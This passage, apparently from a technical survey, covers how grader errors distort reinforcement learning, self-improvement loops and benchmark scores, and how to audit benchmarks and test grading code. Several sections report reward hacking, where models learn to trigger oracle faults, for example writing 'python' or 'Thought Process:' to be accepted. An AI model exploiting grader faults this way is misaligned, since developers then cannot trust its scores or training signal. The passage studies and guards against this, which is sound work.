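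Oracle errors also affect tasks where every candidate is wrong. A perfect oracle gives a group of eight wrong candidates equal rewards, which gives GRPO no learning signal. With *f* = 0.05, at least one of the eight passes 34% of the time, and the update then makes a wrong answer more likely. If acceptance is random, these updates tend to cancel out over many groups, but none of them moves the model towards the right answer. Rad and colleagues show that, in their theory, a model with no chance of producing a correct solution never learns to produce one.

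Rao and colleagues, who found that acceptances on hard problems are more often false, also report that this may harm training. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected solution. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drawing 16 solutions per problem instead of two increased the number of usable pairs from 5,246 to 16,241, but the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was lower, at 20.7 instead of 21.7. They blame lucky guesses, but also argue that learning from very unlikely solutions destabilises training even when the solutions are correct. The one-point difference is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

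Finally, *τ* may be close to *f* on some tasks even if the averages are far apart. Gupta and Joshi describe an oracle without a stored reference that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. Its false-accept rate also rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the candidates got stronger. Gupta and Joshi measured this outside reinforcement learning, but a model also gets stronger during training, so rates measured before training may not hold at the end.

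### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Some experiments have found that models can learn despite many wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves *τ* − *f* at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. The survey also describes a study by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by three to nearly five.

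Wrong references are more harmful than random reversals, because the oracle consistently rejects the right answer to a question and accepts the same wrong one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that models can learn from entirely wrong labels. They had GPT-5 Pro list every acceptable answer to each problem, compared the labels with these answers using a symbolic checker and a model judge, and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right.

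They removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. The average drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. The wrong labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so training probably reinforced mistakes it already tended to make.

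Zhu and Kang found that errors made by people did similar harm. They corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

The model's first-attempt accuracy rose above its starting level even when every label was wrong, which should have made it unlearn what it knew. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Gupta and Joshi cite a result for the same model in which random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

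Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who sees a model improve under a doubtful oracle should therefore also train one on random rewards and compare the gains. This matters for the whole literature because, of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

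If a developer knows the error rates, the training algorithm can compensate for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections. One needs only the false-rejection rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending some rejected candidates to a second checker. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics from a related method. Neither paper's approach fixes wrong references. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction that uses only false rejections failed on wrong labels even when researchers supplied the true error rates.

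### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An oracle may accept some kinds of wrong answer more readily than others. Suppose one wrong candidate in a hundred contains a feature that the oracle always accepts, and the oracle accepts 4% of the rest. The average *f* is still about 5%, so the averages look normal. But a candidate with the feature earns 1.00, while a correct one without it earns 0.90, so training favours candidates with the feature. As they become more common, *f* rises towards 1.

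In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults of this kind in an oracle for adding and subtracting decimal numbers, where the right answer is easy to compute. They trained two models for 500 steps, then tested them on new sums. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of them.

| Fault in the oracle | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
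| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models learned to avoid false rejections that followed a consistent pattern. When the oracle rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still improved. False acceptances did more damage, and how much depended on what the models wrote along with the word that triggered acceptance. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did mostly sound arithmetic after it, but those that learned to write "python" produced something like code and then put an arbitrary number in the answer box.

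Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases to find out what makes the difference. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and usually appeared in worse-than-average answers. It levelled off too early when the phrase usually appeared in better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers gradually disappeared. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so that fault didn't harm it.

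The average false-accept rate predicted these outcomes poorly. An oracle that accepted near misses only on one side of the right value had a lower initial *f* than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained on it ended up worse. It also matters how reliably the oracle rewards the feature it wrongly accepts. When the oracle accepted "python" only half the time, a correct answer earned twice as much reward on average, and the models stopped exploiting the fault.

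Models have also exploited faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. But models do not always exploit such faults. Weak tests for MBPP's Python exercises raised the training reward by 8.4 points without harming accuracy on held-out problems, and false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. The survey found no training studies of agents, which can often access more of the grader than models that only write answers.

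Occasionally using a better oracle helps, but it helps less where the fault is most damaging. In the arithmetic experiments, using the true oracle at every tenth step was enough to reduce an early plateau to a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the true oracle at every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the feature the faulty oracle accepted and learned to combine it with correct answers.

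Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured an earlier form of the problem, reward-model overoptimisation, in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimised language-model outputs against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell. Exact checks, which many researchers hoped would avoid this, do so only if they have no fault that the model can exploit.

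### The winner's curse

Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new candidates, so chance errors in individual verdicts tend to average out. Chance matters more in a self-improvement loop, where a system proposes changes to its own instructions or code, tests each on a small set of tasks and keeps the best. Even with a perfect oracle, some changes will suit those tasks by chance, so the highest score partly reflects luck.

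Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the size of the effect. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the measured gains of *K* proposals, *h*² the share of their variance that is real, and *κ* the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's measured gain is on average *σκ* above the mean of the proposals, but its true gain is only *h*²*σκ* above it. The rest is luck:

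overstatement = (1 − *h*²)*σκ*

With ten proposals, *κ* is about 1.54. If *h*² = 0.5 and *σ* = 2 points, the winner scores about 3.1 points above the average proposal, but half of that is noise, so the measured gain overstates the true gain by about 1.5 points. Measuring on four times as many tasks would cut the noise variance from 2 to 0.5, which would raise *h*² to 0.8 and lower the overstatement to about 0.5 points.

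The formula assumes normally distributed effects and a fresh set of tasks each time, and it describes the winner before the system decides whether to keep it. Keeping only changes with a measured gain can add to the bias. For example, a single change that lowers accuracy by 3 points, measured with a standard error of 3 points, will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and its measured gain will then be 4.6 points too high on average.

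In the main study, Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions, making four proposals in each round. The tasks were GSM8K, TREC (sorting questions into 50 types) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77). The loop scored proposals on the same 16, 64 or 256 items in every round, and the researchers tested the results on 600 held-out items. The final score on the reused items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. A larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain on the held-out items rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference on GSM8K.

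None of the stricter acceptance rules beat the simplest one over complete runs, even though only 4% to 39% of proposals after the first round were real improvements in the exploratory runs.

| Rule | Keeps the best proposal if | True final gain with 16 items, compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It scores higher than the current version | n/a |
| McNemar test | Its lead is statistically significant at 5% | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower for the two models on TREC |
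| Select-then-confirm | It wins on one half of the items and then on the other | 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower |
| Bayes gate | Its estimated true gain is positive, given results from a pilot | 2.1 ± 1.1 points lower |

The last two differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to prefer the stricter rules. Sixteen items are rarely enough to establish a real improvement, so a demanding test also rejects good changes. Greedy acceptance may also become stricter on its own, because once a lucky version is accepted, later proposals have to beat its inflated score on the same items. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this but did not isolate the cause.

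The problem also affects newer tools such as GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. With Qwen3.5-4B and 16 validation items, that score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, but the true gain was 19.2. On Banking77, it rose by 18.8 points, but the true gain was 1.2.

### What fresh items can correct

As a remedy, Hu and Tang propose scoring both the starting version and the current one on items the loop has never used for selection. In their loops with 16 selection items, scoring both versions on 64 fresh items took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items.

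Testing on fresh items removes the luck of selection but not a systematic oracle fault. If a rewritten instruction only changes the answer format in a way that confuses the parser, as in the earlier example of differential error, the pass rate rises from 13.5% to 18% on both selection and fresh items. More fresh items would only measure this false gain more precisely. The study could not have revealed such a fault, because its selection and held-out items were scored by the same rule. The prompt used to generate new instructions even described how that rule parses a response.

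An evaluator can separate the two errors by scoring the starting and final versions three times: on the selection items, on fresh items with the same oracle, and on those fresh items with a more trustworthy oracle, such as careful human marking. The drop in measured gain from the first scoring to the second estimates how much of the gain came from luck in selection, and any further drop in the third estimates how much came from the oracle's errors. If no better oracle is available for the whole set, the evaluator can have people mark a random sample of the fresh outputs, or plant known faults to test the oracle.

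## Checking the tasks and reference answers

An evaluator should check the items before relying on any verdicts based on them. An item is a task together with whatever the grader checks candidates against, such as a stored answer or a set of tests. Defective items are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the agent reported a major defect in 25.7% of the tasks.

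A full audit of an item set has these steps:

1. Flag suspect items, using the models' answers, statistics on which models passed which items, or logs of failed runs.
2. Investigate each suspect with tools, for example by running its tests or looking up the original exam.
3. Have qualified people judge the item before they see what any model concluded about it.
4. Send disagreements to a further reviewer.
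5. Correct the item, or remove it if nobody can repair it.
6. Publish the result as a new version and keep the old one available.
7. Rescore every system on the new version.

### The defects to look for

The simplest defect is a wrong reference answer. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes questions where the source gives B as the answer but MMLU lists C. A reference answer can also become outdated, for example when medical advice changes.

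A task is ambiguous or underspecified if a competent reader cannot tell from it what will pass. Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt to sort some records, with a test that accepts only descending order by a second field the prompt doesn't mention. In a real case from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked set of bug reports, the original code change fixed three separate problems in one mathematical function, and the tests cover all three. The task describes only one of them, so a model that fixes only that one will fail.

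An overly strict test requires details that don't matter to the user. In another SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. A working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Overly strict tests and underspecified tasks both lower *τ*, but the remedy may differ. The evaluator should add the missing requirement to the prompt if it matters, and loosen the test if it doesn't.

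A low-coverage test checks too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. This raises *f*, and studying failures won't reveal the defect. Finally, a misleading prompt suggests the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. This is especially a problem when comparing systems, because those that follow instructions most closely are penalised most.

Whether issues come mainly from the instructions or the evaluation depends on how the benchmark decides what is correct. In mathematics and science, where the grader usually compares a final answer, Wang and colleagues traced about two thirds of the issues to the instructions. In safety and retrieval benchmarks, which often rely on judges and long lists of criteria, more than half of the issues were in the evaluation. The share of tasks with a major defect was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in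 medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%).

### Models that agree against the key

An easy way to find wrong reference answers is to look for questions where strong models agree with one another but not with the reference answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, applied this idea on a small scale by flagging every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and checking it against the original exam. It found two wrong reference answers among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams. The other flagged questions were difficult, needed an image, or referred to a question that the model had not received.

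Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied a stricter rule to MMLU in a December 2026 preprint, which EconoTimes described in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 of the questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. MMLU-Redux, the expert review published with *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had already flagged 34 of these. Yue and Vance found wrong keys for 29 of the remaining 35 and left six unresolved.

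The answer key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different option from the models. A typical question was what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the purchase adds to domestic spending exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

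This record does not hold for harder questions or weaker models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight answers to each question in several medical benchmarks. When all eight agreed, they contradicted the key 13.4% of the time on MedQA, 22.3% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. Since 29% of the MedXpertQA questions had a unanimous answer, the unanimous answer contradicted the key on about 23% of the benchmark. If 3% of the benchmark's keys were wrong, those errors could explain at most 13% of the contradictions, and the models would be wrong in the rest.

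Agreement among models is limited evidence that a reference answer is wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on the 1,500 questions of MMStar, a benchmark about images. On 134 questions, every usable answer was the same and contradicted the key. But when two models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers paired their answers at random across questions. Some of this agreement may come from wrong keys, since two models that give the same correct answer are then both marked wrong. The researchers treat the 134 questions only as possible errors, and people would have to check them against something other than more model answers.

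### Odd response statistics

Unanimity also misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 MMLU questions, but all twelve models agreed on an answer other than the original key for only 34 of them.

Some of these cases leave a trace in the pattern of passes and failures. Stanford AI Lab describes a way to find them, from the paper *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). The researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They then calculate three statistics:

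- The item–total correlation measures whether models that pass this question also tend to have high total scores.
- The inter-item correlation measures whether models that pass this question also tend to pass each of the others.
- The scalability coefficient measures how rarely models pass a harder question while failing an easier one, compared with chance.

If the questions all measure one ability and answers are otherwise independent, the correlations should not be negative. In an invented example, twelve models answer a question with a wrong key. The six stronger models give the right answer and so fail, while three of the six weaker ones give the keyed answer and pass. The correlation between being a stronger model and passing is about −0.58, which would put the question near the top of the list for review.

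If all twelve models had failed, their scores would not have varied and there would be no correlation to calculate. It is therefore better to look both for negative correlations and for questions where every model disagrees with the reference answer. A negative correlation is only a reason to inspect a question, since a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest of the set could also produce one.

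The researchers tested the statistics on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, where human annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Each statistic ranked many of the invalid questions near the top of its list, with few more after that, and different statistics ranked different ones highly. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the best result, 84% of these were invalid. This figure measures how well the method saves reviewers' time, not how many defects remain further down the list.

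The same researchers had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, make a first pass through 100 GSM8K questions. It received each question, the key and several models' responses, and 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid were invalid. People who inspected the same questions found about 30 invalid, but only one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. In the other 28 or so, the grader caused the problem, for example by rejecting "$4.00" when the key was 4, so an auditor who read only the questions and keys would have missed these.

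Finding some defects requires a reviewer with particular knowledge. ThaiExam is a benchmark made from Thai school and professional exams, partly by scanning printed pages. A native speaker found that the scanning software had confused the Thai digit for seven with the similar-looking digit for three, which changed the questions and invalidated their answer keys. The reviewer also found questions whose answers depended on Thai cultural norms, which someone working from a translation could easily have missed.

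### Failure traces and the SWE-bench audits

Coding tasks don't have short answers that models can agree on, so auditors usually start with failed runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of this kind. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

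OpenAI had already reviewed this set in 2024, when three software experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems and it kept these 500. For the new audit, it selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 problems: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for functionality missing from the description, and 5.1% had other defects.

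The 59.4% applies to problems selected because a model struggled with them. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the audit did not examine 362 of the benchmark's problems. Applying 59.4% to the whole benchmark would overstate the known defects more than threefold.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks taken from the history of public and private code repositories. By July it had audited that benchmark too, and it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

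An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. The company then reviewed these tasks in two ways. For the agent-assisted review, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied how models had failed. Reading the code matters because a requirement missing from the prompt may be obvious from the project's conventions. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher made the final judgment.

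In the other review, five trained engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis, which reduced the risk that they would simply repeat it. They escalated disagreements and cases of low confidence.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
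| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all tasks where low coverage was the main defect | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers agreed with 74% of the agents' choices of defect category. The engineers were more likely to call a task broken and to select several defects for it, and the two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that the agent-assisted review was conservative. But some of the gap may come from the definition of "broken". Deciding whether a programmer should have inferred a missing requirement is partly a matter of opinion, unlike checking whether a key matches the source exam. An audit should therefore publish both counts, as this one did, rather than only the rounded estimate of 30%.

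### Broken tasks that models still pass

Candidates can pass broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails 19.7% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it still passed broken tasks making up at least 10.3% of the benchmark, or just over a third of the broken tasks.

Low-coverage tests explain only some of these passes. By the engineers' count, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks. Low coverage was the main defect in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with a different main defect. The model may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, known the original fix from its training data, or copied it from the commit history.

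GPT-5.2 showed direct evidence of prior knowledge on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

This makes the headline score hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% overall could have scored anywhere from about 72% to 100% on the sound tasks. It would be about 72% if the model passed every broken task, and 100% if all its failures were on broken tasks. Adding the broken tasks to the model's score would be wrong, because it has already received credit for many of them.

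### How far to trust an automated auditor

Automated audits have become cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses language models to compare a task's description, tests and reference solution with one another. It audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15. But an automated auditor is also an oracle that can raise false alarms and miss errors, so it needs the same scrutiny as the graders it examines.

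Wang and colleagues had people check 56 of the major issues their agent reported in 12 widely used benchmarks. The reviewers fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. To measure how many defects the agent missed, Wang and colleagues used repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed independently. The agent found 14 of the 21 defects, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged the two SWE-bench Verified tasks described above, the one with the unnamed function and the one with three fixes, without access to OpenAI's article.

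These figures allow a rough correction of the 25.7%. Multiplying it by the share of reports that are right removes the false alarms, and dividing by the share of defects the agent finds restores the misses:

0.257 × 0.73 / 0.67 ≈ 0.28

The two errors nearly cancel, and the result is almost the same with partial matches. This is only a plausibility check, because the reviewers did not sample from all 168 benchmarks, and the test on Terminal-Bench 2 used an earlier model that could also read logs of agents' runs.

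The main audit by Wang and colleagues used only the task files, without such logs. On benchmarks where they also ran an audit with logs, the files-only audit classed as major only about 53% of the major issues that the audit with logs found. Some problems, such as a missing program or a test environment that has changed over time, appear only when an agent runs the task. But the auditing agent noticed some ambiguous descriptions and leaked tests more readily from the files. Reviewers checked 25 major issues that the auditing agent had reported in SWE-bench Verified using logs, and fully confirmed 92% of them.

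*From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical questions, describes a careful automated review of its reference answers. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answers to 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models had missed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve had solved. The researchers shuffled the groups together and withheld the twelve models' answers. Claude had to choose its own answer before assessing the reference answer. Whenever it questioned a reference answer, the researchers told a second reviewer to defend that answer, and the objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected it.

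| Questions | Reviewed | Objections that stood | Of these, key simply wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 |
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The second reviewer rejected 11 of the 136 initial objections. Most of the other 125 concerned ambiguous questions or questions with a second answer as defensible as the keyed one. Only 22 keys were wrong, and three were outdated. Replacing every disputed key with the auditor's preferred answer would have given many ambiguous questions a new key that was no better than the old one. It would be safer to accept several answers, rewrite the question or remove it.

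The zero in the last row is encouraging but doesn't prove those keys are right. Finding no objections in 60 questions is still consistent with an objection rate of up to 5%. The auditor may also share a misconception with the twelve models, and asking a model to argue the other side may not reveal it. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved documents with evidence against the answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. That difference is useful, but most of the wrong answers still didn't change, so disputed questions need a person who can check the sources.

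### Correcting, versioning and rescoring

An evaluator who has confirmed a defect can correct the item, remove it or abandon the benchmark. OpenAI stopped recommending both coding benchmarks. The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that FutureHouse estimated about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading, then released a smaller, vetted subset. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

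Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, mostly corrected its own benchmark, FrontierMath. The benchmark consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, in a base set called Tiers 1–3 and a harder set called Tier 4. On 11 May 2026, Epoch warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

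Version 2 followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The changes affected 147 of the 350 original problems (42%), more than first estimated. Epoch removed 14% of Tier 4 but less than 2% of the easier problems, so Tier 4 scores from before and after the update are less comparable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose and the rankings remained similar. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

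Epoch also kept version 1 available and recorded in a dated changelog how many problems it had corrected or removed in each tier. Without such a record, readers could mistake the rise in scores for progress by the models. Anyone who cites a FrontierMath score now needs to give the version as well.

If only the answer key was wrong, the evaluator can rescore the stored answers with the corrected key, and any change in score comes entirely from the correction. If the wording of the task changed, the models have to attempt it again, because their old answers were to a different question. Comparing a newer model's score on the new version with an older model's score on the old version would mix the effect of the rewording with the difference between the models.

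### Items that nobody flagged

Both reviews of SWE-Bench Pro covered only the 286 tasks flagged by the same filter, so neither count includes broken tasks among the other 445. The reviews' agreement therefore doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed, and nobody has reported that number. If the filter found only two thirds of the broken tasks, as the agent did on Terminal-Bench 2, the engineers' count of 249 would imply about 125 more. There is no particular reason to expect the filter to miss that many, but the published figures don't rule it out.

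Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would put an upper limit on how many are broken. Suppose reviewers examined 100 of the 445 and found none broken. If a share *q* of the tasks were broken, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − *q*)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3%. This gives a 95% confidence limit of about 13 broken tasks among the 445. The exact limit is 11, because the sample includes nearly a quarter of the tasks. If reviewers found five broken tasks, the best estimate would be 22 among all 445, with a plausible range of about 7 to 50.

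It is best to mix the sample of unflagged tasks with the flagged ones and not tell the reviewers which are which, as *From Small to Large* did with its medical questions. Engineers who know that every task they review was flagged may be too ready to find a fault. The mixture would measure both how many defects the filter missed and how readily the reviewers find fault with ordinary tasks.

Two separate audits of the same items can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Among the MMLU keys that Yue and Vance compared, experts had corrected 85, and unanimous opposition from models helped identify 63 wrong keys, 34 of which the experts had also corrected. If the two methods find errors independently, unanimity detects about 34/85, or 40%, of all wrong keys. The total would then be about 63/0.4, or 158, which is 2.9% of the questions. The two methods together found 114, so about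 44 would remain. The true number is probably higher, because obvious errors are easier for both experts and models to find, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if the methods were independent.

### Shared beliefs and unearned passes

An audit that examines only disagreements between the models and the answer key can find errors that lower the models' scores, but not errors that raise them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 800 questions correctly. On 20 of the 30, the model is right but is marked wrong. On the other ten, it gives the same wrong answer as the key and is marked correct. Its score is therefore 790. The audit corrects the 20 and raises the score to 810, which is one percentage point too high instead of one too low.

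Corrections to real benchmarks tend to raise scores. On MMLU, crediting the shared answer in the 61 cases where it was right adds 1.1 points to each of the twelve models' scores. Removing the 125 disputed medical questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. Wang and colleagues report average increases of 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 after removing flagged tasks. A rise in scores is not in itself evidence that the audit was right, because removing questions that every model failed raises every score whether or not the questions were defective. The rise can still be justified, since a wrong key denies a point to a model that answered correctly.

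The remedy is to review accepted candidates as well as rejected ones. For questions with stored answers, reviewers should solve a random sample of the items that most models pass, without seeing the key or the models' answers, and then compare their solutions with the key. For code, they should read accepted programs and check whether each does everything the task requires. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified began with problems that o3 often failed, so it provides little evidence about low-coverage tests elsewhere in the benchmark. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro did look for such tests. Even among tasks that a filter had already selected, they identified low-coverage tests as the main defect in more than twice as many tasks as the agent-assisted review did.

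## Testing the grading code with known answers and planted faults

Sound items are of little use if the code that applies them is faulty. In the hand-checked GSM8K sample, the grader caused nearly all the invalid items. An evaluator can find many such faults by testing the grader on candidates whose correct verdicts are already known. These known-answer controls take little effort, and a team can run them automatically whenever the grader changes.

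### Four known-answer controls

The cheapest controls come first:

1. A run that does nothing must fail. An agent ends the session at once, a coding system submits the program unchanged, or a model gives an empty reply.
2. A run that only says the right words must fail. For example, an agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through but never issues it.
3. The reference solution must pass.
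4. A correct alternative must pass, such as "$4.00" where the key holds 4, or a working program that uses a different method from the reference.

The first control catches a grader that accepts everything, the second catches one that checks the agent's messages but not the database, and the third catches one that rejects everything.

A grader may be working properly even if it passes an agent that does nothing. For example, when a customer asks for a refund that the shop's rules forbid, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The problem then is in the task, because a careful agent and an idle one both leave the database unchanged.

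Each control should go through the same steps as a real candidate. Passing the stored answer directly to the comparison function skips the parser, the time limits and the software environment, where many faults occur. Even a control that goes through every step can miss a fault that affects the submitted and reference answers equally. For example, the earlier parser that stops at a comma would accept the reference answer "1,250" because it reads both copies as "1". It would also accept "1,900", so adding some plausible wrong answers to the controls helps expose such faults.

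For code, the correct alternative should come from somebody who has not read the reference solution. Otherwise it may copy incidental details, and the control will miss overly strict tests like those in SWE-Bench Pro. Correct alternatives are common enough to matter. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, cites a sample of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, 45 of which differed in code from the developers' own patch. A grader that accepts a few correct alternatives may still be too strict. If it rejects 30% of them, it will still accept five in a row 17% of the time.

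### What grading leaves behind

A grader that compares end states can damage the thing it grades, as tau-bench's reward function did when it left the reference solution's changes in the agent's database. Chen's audit therefore adds five state checks to the known-answer controls:

- Grading must not alter what it grades. The evaluator takes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the database before and after grading and compares the two.
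- Grading must agree with itself. Scoring the same finished run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- Verdicts must not depend on order. If scoring a batch of runs in a different order changes a verdict, something has carried over from one run to the next, such as a cached result.
- Grading must recover from exceptions. If the evaluator makes the grader raise an error halfway through, the grader must restore the state and report the error.
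- Ending a session must leave the database as the agent left it, with no extra actions in the log.

Reporting the error matters because a grader that suppresses it still has to return a verdict. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system for repairing security vulnerabilities that runs an attack against the patched program and records whether the attack worked, was blocked, or was inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing test code make a run inconclusive, and inconclusive runs never count in the patch's favour. If they counted as blocked attacks, a patch that broke the build would look like a successful repair.

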